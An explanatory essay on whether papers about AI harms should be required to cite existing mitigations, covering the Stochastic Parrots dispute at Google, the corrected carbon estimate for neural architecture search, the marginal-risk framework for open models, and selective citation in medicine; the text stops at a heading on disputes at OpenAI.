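# Should risk papers be required to cite existing mitigations?

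## The demand and the dispute that made it known

A risk paper is a paper or report that mainly describes or estimates a harm that a technology can cause. In artificial intelligence (AI), reviewers of such papers sometimes object that engineers have already dealt with the harm, or are dealing with it, and that the authors should have mentioned this. Often the reviewer works for the company that makes the system. A reviewer may use the objection to request a few more references or to block the paper, and people disagree about how much weight it deserves.

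The question drew wide attention in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru left Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team. She and the company gave different accounts of how she left, but both said her departure followed Google's request that she withdraw a paper she had written with several colleagues and submitted to a conference (Fortune, 2020). The paper was about the risks of large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words are likely to occur together, and that can write fluent text. Google was already using one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

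### What the paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared in March 2021 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether researchers had thought enough about the risks of ever larger language models and about ways to reduce them. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, shared first authorship with Gebru. They and their colleagues surveyed other researchers' findings and ran no new experiments. Omitting relevant work weakens a survey more than it weakens a paper that reports its own measurements.

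They described four kinds of harm. One came from the great deal of energy and money it takes to train large models. They relied on an earlier estimate of carbon emissions for this point. The people who suffer first from a warming climate are seldom the people who benefit from the models. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives to suffer the environmental effects of English language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

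Another harm came from the training data. Developers collect text from the internet, where some people write far more than others. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Models pick up the stereotypes in such text, and the collections had grown too large for anyone to document properly.

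The authors also worried about wasted effort. Researchers were putting a lot of work into models that scored well on tests of language understanding but, in the authors' view, understood nothing, and this came at the expense of other approaches.

Last, they argued that fluent text misleads people because readers assume that somebody meant it. They described a language model as the "stochastic parrot" of the title, which stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. As an example of harm from fluent but wrong output, they cited the arrest of a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Arabic Facebook post saying "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

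To reduce these risks, the authors also urged researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs before starting, to collect only as much data as they could document, and to hold "pre-mortems", exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. The complaint from Google was that the authors had left out particular research. It cannot have been that the paper, at least in its final form, ignored mitigation.

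### What Google objected to

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that in late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several of her team members. The first objections to the paper were in a document that Kacholia gave to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, telling him he could read it to Gebru but not send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and the notes she took at the time, the document had no specific edits but contained complaints that the authors treated their topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and an assertion that Google had engineered all its own applications of the technology to avoid such problems.

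Jeff Dean, who then headed Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff on 3 December. Platformer printed it in full, along with an email that Gebru had sent to colleagues, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication and that its authors had "ignored too much relevant research". For example, he wrote that they had "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies" when discussing the environment, and had not taken account of recent research on how to mitigate bias. He named no particular study.

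Dean soon made the objection more general in a public statement. Information Age (2020) quoted him as saying that to highlight risks without pointing out ways to understand and mitigate them "misses the mark on helping with these problems". Dave and Dastin, reporting for Reuters that month on a new Google review of papers on "sensitive topics", said he had objected to dwelling on potential harms without discussing efforts underway to address them.

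The email complains of overlooked research, an ordinary scholarly fault that can occur in a paper about anything. The statement implies a further duty, specific to papers about harm, to describe what people are doing about the danger.

### How well the objections stood up

MIT Technology Review obtained the draft from Bender and reported in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* that it had 128 references, a notably long list. The draft mentioned several efforts to make language models smaller and cheaper to run, and others to measure their bias, but the authors had judged these efforts not enough. Bender told the magazine that she was "very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including".

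The 128 references only partly address Dean's objection, because a long list can still omit the right ones. The published version, which has 158, gives a better idea of where he had a point.

Bender and colleagues had a fair reply on efficiency. They listed techniques for shrinking a model, including distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save space. They granted that some of the resulting models matched or beat the original BERT, but argued that such models still need large amounts of data and considerable processing power. They also cited a workshop on efficient language processing, a call by other researchers for "green AI", and online tools for measuring energy use. This reply addresses the mitigation and gives a reason for thinking the problem remains, though a reader may find it too brief.

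The reply to Dean is weaker on bias. Much of the paper's discussion of bias is about measuring it. Auditors usually rely on software that scores text for toxicity, and one widely used scorer rates sentences as more toxic when they contain words that identify marginalized groups. Auditors also have to know beforehand which social groups to check, and standards of what is offensive keep shifting. The paper does look closely at one mitigation, filtering training data. The developers of a large dataset had removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues accepted that this might remove pornography and some hate speech, but argued that it would also remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people. They wrote much less about making an already trained model less biased, which Dean may well have had in mind. MIT Technology Review's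 description of the draft likewise mentions work on measuring bias, not on reducing it. Dean's second example, bias, therefore seems stronger than his first, energy use. But according to Simonite, he repeated the point about energy so often inside Google that some researchers joked about carving his objection to section three, one of the paper's eight sections, on his tombstone.

Other critics asked why anyone at Google was raising the objection, without addressing its content. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that the company's reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. One researcher's experience cannot establish what reviewers did across the company, but it suggests that they held this paper to an unusual standard, which needs some explanation when the paper's subject is a technology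 that Google sells.

As Simonite noted, many AI researchers knew that complaints about citations typically end with the authors revising the paper. But the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change wrote in an open letter, quoted by Information Age, that in this case the authors received no written feedback from the leadership and had no chance to revise. Gebru wrote a six-page response asking how she might change the paper to save it. Google explained its reticence by saying that managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company, Simonite reported. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

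### Notice, and how Gebru left

Dean also complained about procedure. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, that this one had arrived a day before its deadline, and that its authors had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. Vice reported that Gebru had put the paper into internal review on 7 October and that it was approved a day later. Her colleagues did not deny the short notice but replied in the Google Walkout letter that it was normal. By their figures, most approvals came right before the deadline, and 41% came after it. Gebru added that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing began. According to Simonite, she had also told Dean about it in October. None of that amounts to a formal review, but Gebru's colleagues were disputing how often Google enforced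 the rule, not whether it existed.

Gebru and Google also disagreed about whether she had resigned. After the order to withdraw the paper, Gebru wrote to Kacholia that she would take her name off it if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she planned to resign after a transition period, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Around the same time, she sent a mailing list of colleagues the angry email that Platformer printed, in which she told them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference.

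Kacholia refused the offer and ended her employment immediately, citing the email to the list as conduct "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru said she had made no such decision. She wrote on Twitter that she had asked for "simple conditions" and had promised to respond after her vacation, and she told NPR that people had coined a word for what Google had done to her, "resignated". The accounts largely agree on the sequence of events but differ on whether she resigned. Resolving that disagreement would not show whether the paper should have cited more research on mitigation.

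### Inherent and residual risk

A mitigation is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. A mitigation claim is a statement, public or internal, that a measure has removed or reduced a particular harm. Inherent risk is the risk before counting any mitigations, and residual risk is the risk that remains after counting the effect they actually have.

Suppose a landlord owns a thousand identical flats, and without alarms, fires would injure ten tenants in a decade, which is the inherent risk. The landlord fits an alarm in every flat. A working alarm prevents nine injuries in ten, so his mitigation claim is that the risk has fallen to one. But half of the alarms have dead batteries. The expected number of injuries falls from five to 0.5 in the flats with working alarms and stays at five in the others, so the residual risk is 5.5.

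The same sum in general form is:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness)

The landlord used an effectiveness of 0.9, which is right for a working alarm, but the figure for the whole building is 0.45. If the tenants' association publishes a report that gives ten injuries as the present danger and leaves out the alarms, it misleads its readers by about as much as the landlord does with his figure of one. Someone has to test the batteries to find the right number.

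In the Google dispute, filtering the training data was a mitigation. The assertion that Google had engineered its products to avoid the pitfalls was an internal mitigation claim, and Dean's reference to "much greater efficiencies" was a public one. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues were writing mostly about a whole class of technology, including models that Google had not built and did not control, while the internal document, as Gebru remembered it, concerned the risk left over in Google's own products. Both could have been right, because a company's safeguards may work well in its search engine without protecting the users of somebody else's model.

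### Three demands

Google's objections and its orders to Gebru ran together three demands, which ask very different things of an author.

The mildest version of the demand is that authors must cite known mitigations. Most of Dean's email fits this version. An author can meet it by adding a paragraph and some references, which Bender offered to do. It doesn't require any particular opinion of the mitigations, so an author who lists them and calls them inadequate has met it in full, even if the system's maker thinks that verdict unfair.

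A heavier demand is that authors show that the harm survives the mitigations. If training really had become far more efficient, as Dean wrote, then citing the newer research would not be enough, and the authors would have to explain why the environmental cost was still worth worrying about. Showing this sometimes requires access that authors don't have. Anyone can read the published research on distillation, but only someone inside Google could check whether the company had in fact engineered its products to avoid every pitfall, and even Gebru, who worked there, could not get a copy of the document that made that claim. If no one has tested a fix, the authors cannot show that the harm survives it, so their paper fails. In the landlord's building, the tenants would have to test the batteries themselves before they could print anything.

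The strongest form of the demand is a veto, under which a paper may not appear if someone says that the harm has been mitigated. Nothing the authors write can satisfy it, because the obstacle is someone else's statement. Google came fairly close to this in practice, though nobody there announced such a rule and Dean's stated grounds were quality and late notice. Unnamed reviewers asserted that Google's products avoided the problems, managers ordered the paper withdrawn, and no round of revision followed. The authors could still publish the paper if they removed the names of Google's employees. The published version names four authors. According to a note at the end, it was the work of seven, some of whom had to remove their names because their employer required it.

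Someone can accept one of these demands and reject the others. For example, a person can consistently think that the authors should have cited more work on reducing bias and that Google had no good reason to order the paper withdrawn. The main positions on risk papers in general differ over which demands to accept. People who would require authors to account for mitigations accept the citation demand and, in stricter versions, the survival demand. People who think a mitigation claim should never decide publication reject the veto, and they are wary of the survival demand because a company that controls the evidence could use it as a veto. A middle position keeps the duty to cite but gives a mitigation claim only as much weight as the evidence supports, which moves much of the burden of proof from the authors to whoever says the problem is fixed.

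## The case for requiring authors to account for mitigations

People who would require authors to account for mitigations argue that readers of a risk paper, such as legislators and safety engineers, usually want to know how much harm to expect. That depends on existing defences. A paper that describes the danger but leaves out the defences can be accurate in every sentence and still give readers a badly wrong estimate. The omission is then a flaw in the reasoning, even if the reviewer who points it out has a selfish motive.

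### Total evidence

This argument rests on the requirement of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Under this rule, anyone judging how probable a claim is must use all the relevant evidence they have. Arguments that only make a conclusion probable need the rule because one more fact can overturn them. Valid deductive arguments don't need it. If all whales are mammals and Moby Dick is a whale, then Moby Dick is a mammal, whatever else one learns about him.

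Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, gave a medical example in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). A doctor gives penicillin to Jones, a patient with a streptococcal infection. Nearly everyone with such an infection recovers quickly on penicillin, so Jones almost certainly will too. But if Jones has a rare strain that resists penicillin, he almost certainly won't, because hardly anyone with that strain recovers quickly. Both arguments have true premises and no errors in reasoning, yet they lead to opposite predictions. The doctor should rely on the one that uses everything she knows.

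A risk paper that ignores mitigations is like a prognosis that mentions a patient's infection but not the penicillin used to treat it. A company engineer who says that a harm has a fix, but doesn't mention the cases in which the fix fails, is like a doctor who mentions the penicillin but not that the strain is resistant to it. Anyone who argues that authors must count mitigations because conclusions should rest on all the relevant evidence must also accept evidence that the mitigations work badly.

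Carnap's rule doesn't quite amount to a duty for authors, though. It concerns the evidence a person already has, so a citation requirement needs the further premise that authors should make a reasonable search for more. It is also a rule for drawing conclusions, not for publishing. Researchers who only report that a model gave dangerous instructions in a laboratory haven't broken it, because somebody else can combine their finding with what people know about defences. They break it if they conclude from that finding alone that the model will cause a certain amount of harm in the world. The requirement is therefore much easier to defend for papers that estimate a harm than for papers that demonstrate one.

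### Marginal risk

The most developed version of the position in AI comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The open ones are those whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. Critics worried that criminals would misuse open models, since nobody can monitor a downloaded copy or take it back. Kapoor and his co-authors thought that the debate had stalled because people weren't asking how much danger these models added to the danger that already existed. They called this addition the marginal risk, and set out six steps for estimating it:

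1. Threat identification: the analyst names the misuse, the people who might commit it and the resources they have.
2. Existing risk: the analyst works out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Existing defences: the analyst describes what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: the analyst shows what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
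5. Ease of defending against new risks: the analyst considers how defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: the analyst writes down what the estimate takes for granted.

Suppose scammers send a company 1,000 fraudulent emails a day, and its filter stops 95% of them, so 50 get through. An open model then lets the scammers send another 1,000 a day. If the filter stops 95% of these too, the marginal risk is the 50 more that get through. A paper that reported only that the model could write 1,000 scam emails a day would be accurate, but its readers might overestimate the added danger by a factor of 20. The new emails may also be more convincing than the old ones, however. If the filter stops only 70% of them, 300 more get through, and an analyst who assumed 95% would underestimate the added danger by a factor of six.

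Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies, each about a different misuse: personalised email scams, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven. They meant that those studies could not, on their own, establish that open models had increased the risk to society, not that the studies were flawed.

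They also thought the gaps explained why the debate had been so bitter. On biological weapons, for example, some researchers pointed out that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and others answered that the same information was on the internet. Both groups were right, but they were addressing different steps.

Kapoor and colleagues told analysts using this framework to question how good the existing defences are. They warned against assuming that a model is safer because its maker keeps it behind a controlled interface, and cited research in which such safeguards had failed.

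Accounting for existing defences does not always make a risk look smaller. The authors examined two cases in detail. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that searches other software for security flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent. Photoshop had made such fakes possible for years, but people could now adapt an open model to produce images of one particular person, and others could then use it without any skill. Organisations such as Stop NCII get known images taken down from large platforms but cannot do so on smaller or encrypted ones, so a reviewer could correctly point out that takedown schemes exist and the harm would still be serious.

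The judgment about security flaws dates from early 2024, and models have since become far better at finding them. It relied on a stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so a later reader can at least see what to recheck.

Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and a framework that exposes gaps in the case against open models suits those employers. That is a reason to check their ratings of each study carefully, but it doesn't affect the logic of the six steps. The authors also admitted that the framework can't address unforeseen dangers and doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model.

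At least one developer accounts for mitigations when assessing risk. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI weigh the benefits of openness against its marginal risks. They base their estimates of harm on the setting in which people use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how resilient society is. They give little credit to safeguards inside an open model, because users can remove these with further training. They therefore recommend more cautious limits for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities.

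### A carbon estimate that was 88 times too high

The environmental section of *Stochastic Parrots* contains a number that Google's researchers later corrected in detail, so it can serve as a test of what requiring authors to account for mitigations would have achieved.

The number comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from training natural language processing (NLP) models. Developers seldom published their energy use, so the three researchers, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran several models for up to a day each and measured how much power the machines drew. They then combined these measurements with the training times and hardware that developers had reported.

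Their highest figure was for a neural architecture search by a team at Google. In such a search, a program trains thousands of variants of a model in order to find a better design. Strubell's team calculated what the search would have used on eight graphics processors (GPUs) in an average American data centre:

1.515 kilowatts × 274,120 hours × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours

The factor of 1.58 covers cooling and other overheads. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, the total came to 284,019 kilograms of CO2e, a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. Five cars emit about that much over their lifetimes, including fuel.

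*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) corrected the estimate in April of that year. Most of the team worked at Google, and it included Jeff Dean and everyone who had run the original search. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) later reported that the search had emitted 3,223 kilograms, 88 times less than the estimate.

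Most of that factor of 88 is unrelated to mitigation. Strubell's team assumed that the search trained each variant at full size, but the Google team had used a small stand-in. The stand-in needed 2.3 times less computation per step because it was smaller, and a further eight times less because it processed fewer examples at a time. Correcting that assumption alone, still with ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, lowers the estimate to about 15,200 kilograms. The rest of the drop came from equipment. Google's own chips did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy, and its data centre in Georgia had an energy overhead of 10%, compared with an average of 58%. The electricity there was no cleaner than the national average.

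| Stage | CO2e (kg) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Strubell and colleagues | 284,019 | |
| With the true size of the search | about 15,200 | 18.7 times |
| With Google's chips and data centre as well | 3,223 | 4.7 times |

In the terms of the landlord's smoke alarms, the inherent risk was 15,200 kilograms, and efficient hardware reduced it with an effectiveness of 0.79. Even without that hardware, the experiment would not have emitted the estimated 284,019 kilograms. The estimate misdescribed the experiment, which used the small stand-in from the start, though the stand-in could also be called an economy measure because the Google team chose it to save time and money. If a reviewer had made Strubell's team account only for efficient hardware, the published figure would still have been almost 19 times too high. Total evidence covers ordinary facts about the harm as well as mitigations,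 and here the use of the stand-in mattered more than the efficient hardware.

Bender and colleagues repeated the figure and made it somewhat more misleading. They compared the 284 tonnes with the five tonnes that an average person is responsible for in a year. They also wrote that Strubell's team had "trained" a model with architecture search and estimated the emissions from training, but the team never ran the search. A search also has to be run only once, after which anybody can train the resulting design with much lower emissions. Strubell's estimate for training a model of that kind without a search was 192 pounds, or 87 kilograms. A reader who took 284 tonnes as the normal emissions from training would be too high by a factor of more than 3,000. The sentence does mention the search, so careful readers had some warning.

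Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, listed *Stochastic Parrots* among the papers that had repeated the faulty estimate. They cited two other papers for the worse mistake of treating emissions from the search as emissions from training.

The correction also gave Bender's side some support. Besides the search, Patterson and colleagues estimated the emissions from training five large language models, which were much closer to the subject of *Stochastic Parrots*. Their estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, was 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. Their estimate for one of Google's efficient designs was 4.3 tonnes, and they noted that Google's four models together had used less than 0.005% of the company's energy for a year. Still, Google's correction gave a better example of a language model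 with a large carbon footprint than the estimate it corrected.

### What outsiders could have known

A defender of Bender and Strubell could reply that nobody can cite a paper that doesn't exist yet. *Stochastic Parrots* appeared in March 2021, a month before the correction. Carnap's rule also doesn't cover evidence that someone else keeps private, and the correction depended on measurements from inside Google, such as the power its chips drew and the carbon intensity of its electricity in the month of the search.

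Strubell made this reply in a Twitter thread, calling the 2019 estimate completely reasonable given the information available at the time. Strubell conceded that Google's estimate was more correct, but attributed this mainly to its authors' access to proprietary information. The 2019 paper supports much of this. In their results table, Strubell and colleagues left the emissions blank wherever a model had run on Google's own chips, and explained that Google hadn't published how much power these chips drew. The 284-tonne figure was in a separate row, for a search on GPUs.

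But the larger part of the error, the factor of 18.7, didn't depend on any secret. Patterson and colleagues corrected it using the Google team's published description of the search and published training speeds for GPUs. An outsider who had read that description perfectly could have corrected the estimate from 284 tonnes to about 15, though getting from there to three required Google's data. Even the first correction would have been hard because, as the description's authors admitted, the necessary details were scattered over several parts of it. In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues called the faulty estimates "understandable given the lack of access to internal information".

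Requiring a reasonable search would therefore have caught some of the error if the searcher was unusually careful. Nobody outside Google could have met a requirement to show that the harm survives Google's mitigations. Google's researchers drew a similar lesson. Their first recommendation was that people who train large models should measure and publish the energy used, so that others needn't guess at it later. In *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2023), Strubell reported asking Google for exactly that after its researchers sought comments on an early draft. In the published correction, the researchers thank Strubell for suggesting that it cover the large language models.

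Google's researchers made a good argument for the requirement. They wrote that climate change matters too much for people to work on the wrong part of it, and they suspected that manufacturing computers does more damage than running them to train models. If they were right, every paper that repeated the 284-tonne figure drew attention away from the larger problem, so people who care about a harm have the most reason to want its size right.

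### A mitigation that worked while the total grew

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues described four practices that cut emissions from training. Developers can choose a model design that needs 5 to 10 times less computation. They can use chips built for machine learning, which do 2 to 5 times as much work per watt. They can rent space in efficient cloud data centres, which saves another factor of 1.4 to 2, and train where the electricity is clean, which saves a further factor of 5 to 10. The Google researchers showed that these savings were real, calculating in one example that emissions from training a model of the same quality had fallen 747-fold in four years. They predicted that if everyone in the field adopted the practices, total emissions from training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade.

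Past trends gave them some support. They cited research showing that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although computing capacity had grown by 550%. They also reported that machine learning had taken a steady 10% to 15% of Google's energy in the weeks they sampled in 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so a steady share meant that machine learning was using more energy.

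Since then electricity use has risen quickly. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of global supply, according to Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026), and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected this roughly to double by 2030. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reported a further surge. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that consumption will rise from 447 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 565 in 2026, four times the growth that the research Google cited had found over eight years.

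These figures don't refute the forecast. They cover everything data centres do, not only AI, and they measure electricity, while the forecast was about carbon emissions from training. Google's researchers had also made the forecast conditional on everyone adopting the four practices, and the decade isn't over. But the figures do mean that efficiency has not kept data centres' total electricity use down. Strubell had already given a reason to expect this in the podcast with Bender and Hanna. When something becomes cheaper, people often do so much more of it that total consumption rises, which economists call Jevons's paradox. Google reported that training one of its models emitted a fourteenth as much carbon as training GPT-3. If every training run improved by that much but developers carried out 20 times as many, emissions would rise by 43%.

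Training also accounts for only part of the energy that models use. By Google's own count, about three fifths of the energy it spent on machine learning went to running finished models for users. Bender and colleagues had already written that, in commercial use, running a model might take far more energy than training it.

A risk paper in 2022 could have accounted fairly for this mitigation by citing the efficiency research, accepting its measurements as the best available, and explaining that they applied to a single training run, whereas the harm depends on how many runs there are and how many people use the results. The requirement would have improved the paper, and its author could still have concluded that energy use was a serious worry.

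### Missing viewpoints

Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli computer scientist who works on language, found *Stochastic Parrots* one-sided for reasons unrelated to mitigations. He had read an early draft and thought the final version much better. He agreed with most of it and told people to read it, but he made two complaints in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021).

One of Goldberg's objections was that the paper blamed model size for problems that small models also have. A small model can also be wasteful or absorb prejudice from bad data, and some of the largest models were among the more efficient. Readers might wrongly conclude that small models were safe. This objection comes close to a point about mitigation, because making models smaller is one way people try to reduce these harms, and Goldberg doubted that it would help.

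Goldberg's other complaint was political. As he read them, the authors assumed that a language model should reflect the world as it ought to be, and so should not reproduce slurs or subtler forms of disrespect. He thought it at least as reasonable to want a model of language as people really use it. A model trained on text without slurs can't recognise them, so it would be useless for detecting abuse, and a historian who studies a society through its writings needs a model that retains that society's prejudices. He objected that the authors never mentioned this view, though he didn't insist that it was right.

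That is a demand for total evidence in a wider sense, and a rule about mitigations wouldn't satisfy it. Goldberg was asking whether to remove bias at all, so his complaint would have stood even if the authors had listed every known technique for removing it. The wider demand is also harder to turn into a rule, because no one can list every viewpoint on what a language model is for, whereas a reviewer can check whether a paper cites the main work on a defence.

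One reader replied under the essay that Goldberg was arguing against recommendations the authors hadn't made. Goldberg added an update accepting that the passage could be read as a list of things to watch for, in which case he had little quarrel with it. Another reader objected that only people with minority views have to acknowledge the other side. Most research on language models assumed that bigger was better, this reader wrote, and nobody called those papers one-sided.

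That last objection applies to mitigations too. A rule that required only risk papers to discuss the other side would burden a technology's critics but not its promoters. Bender and colleagues cited a survey of papers from three large conferences in 2018 and 2019, in which most of the sampled papers claimed better accuracy alone as their main contribution and none focused on efficiency. If total evidence is the reason for the rule, papers that announce new models must also cite the known harms.

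### Selective citation in medicine

Medicine has much better evidence on what happens when authors may cite as they please. *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman, 2011) used 227 reviews, each pooling several trials of the same question, to identify the earlier trials that each of 1,523 trial reports could have cited. The typical report cited fewer than a quarter of them. Among reports of trials with at least five predecessors, almost half cited one or none. The number of citations hardly rose as the evidence accumulated, so reports of later trials left out the most.

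Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell why the authors had left so much out, and some of them may have had good reasons. But in medicine, researchers who overlook the trials that have already answered their question may give some patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists. This is the closest parallel to a risk paper that overlooks a working mitigation.

In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, Steven Greenberg (2009) traced through 242 papers the claim that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also damages the muscles of people with a certain muscle disease. Four early papers supported the claim and six weakened it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to this early evidence. Greenberg also found authors who cited a hypothesis as if it were fact, and many who repeated the claim without any data of their own.

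Something similar happened to the 284-tonne figure. Strubell's team calculated it for hardware that Google hadn't used. By 2022, according to Patterson and colleagues, more than 1,000 papers had cited the team's paper as the source on machine learning's carbon emissions, and some had mistaken the emissions from a one-off search for those from training a model. Most of those authors presumably meant well, but they took a striking number from a respectable paper without checking what it measured. A duty to account for the evidence would be meant to break that habit.

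*The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, imposes such a duty by requiring research papers to include a panel headed "Research in context". In it, authors describe the earlier evidence and how they searched for it, what their study adds, and what all the evidence together implies. A similar panel in a risk paper would name the known mitigations, describe how the authors looked for them, and explain how much of the harm they think remains. It would take up half a page and require no access to anyone's internal data. Authors must complete the Lancet panel whether their results favour a treatment or count against it, and they may conclude that the earlier evidence was poor.

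## The case against letting a mitigation claim decide publication

In the panel in *The Lancet*, authors judge the earlier evidence themselves. A reviewer who vetoes a risk paper because the harm already has a fix makes that judgment for them, and also for readers, who never see the paper.

### Every paper leaves something out

One argument against letting a claim about missing mitigations decide publication is that reviewers notice different omissions. No paper cites everything relevant, and which gaps look serious depends partly on what the reader cares about. An engineer who works on shrinking language models will notice that a paper on energy use barely covers distillation, while a sociologist may not. If missing literature were enough to stop a paper, it would stop most papers, including most of the trial reports that Robinson and Goodman studied, and nobody proposes that. A reviewer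 who enforces the standard against one paper is therefore applying it selectively, and may be doing so more because of the paper's conclusion than because of its missing citations.

In November 2020, a few weeks before Gebru left Google, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan published a study of scientific mentoring in *Nature Communications*. They found that the more women there were among a young woman's senior co-authors, the less other scientists cited her later papers. Critics were angry that the three had suggested women were better off with male mentors without properly addressing research on gender and citation that offered other explanations. Someone who thought that omission fatal but the gaps in *Stochastic Parrots* trivial, or the reverse, would need to explain the difference, because the complaint in both cases was that the authors had drawn an unwelcome conclusion and skipped the work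 that might have softened it.

The authors retracted the mentoring paper that December, but on other grounds. Experts the journal consulted had confirmed criticisms of how the study identified mentors and measured the quality of mentoring. People of any politics can see that two coauthors aren't necessarily teacher and pupil, but they would find it much harder to agree on what the authors would have concluded if they had read more.

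The best reply is that some omissions have nothing to do with values. The carbon estimate by Strubell's team was too high regardless of one's opinion of Google. Journals also reject papers for ignoring earlier work, and readers rely on them to do it. Readers can't be counted on to spot the gaps themselves, since some of the researchers who repeated the carbon estimate missed them.

This reply is right about omissions that change a result. It suggests that reviewers should have to say what the missing work would change before an omission counts for much. Anyone can check an objection such as "You have overlooked the published description of the search, and with it your figure falls from 284 tonnes to 15." "You paint too bleak a picture" gives readers nothing specific to check, and by Gebru's account the document from Google's reviewers was mostly of that sort. Even an objection that meets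 this standard normally leads to a revised paper.

### Companies that review research on their own products

The person who says a harm has been fixed often works for the company that would lose money if it hadn't. Many companies review what their employees publish, and an employer is generally entitled to make the final decision. But an author whose paper is rejected by one journal can try another, while an employee whose company orders a paper withdrawn has to give up either the paper or her name on it.

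In 2020, for example, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its standard review, which already looked for things like trade secrets, Dave and Dastin reported. Under the new review, researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting on certain subjects. Internal web pages listed dozens of these, including bias in Google's own services, systems that recommend content, self-driving vehicles, the oil industry and China.

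Dave and Dastin described three papers that Google's reviewers had wanted to sound less negative. One was about recommender systems, which services like YouTube use to choose what to show people. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from the real challenges. The draft had listed "concerns" that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The same software can do good on one site and damage on another, but readers of the published version read only about the benefits. The authors also removed all references to Google's products, including YouTube.

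In another paper, researchers showed that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The draft explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After a review that took more than 100 emails, the researchers cut the discussion of these legal risks, though nobody had eliminated the risks themselves. Three years later *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and its complaint included long passages that a model had reproduced almost word for word. In the remaining, milder case, researchers softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate in a paper on understanding a foreign language.

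The evidence for these reports varies. Dave and Dastin saw the recommender draft, heard the correspondence about its tone, and cited internal pages for the policy, but they relied on unnamed people for the cuts to the other two papers. Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, said on the record that stopping good research on grounds other than proper peer review would amount to censorship. Google declined to comment on the story, but it had explained the policy on an internal page, saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year and that the company was working to make its review less cumbersome.

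No reviewer in the three cases is reported to have said that someone had already mitigated the harm, so the cases can't show that Google's mitigation claims were false. They do show that its reviewers changed what papers said about harm for reasons other than accuracy, so a mitigation claim from the same reviewers would deserve checking.

### The disputes at OpenAI

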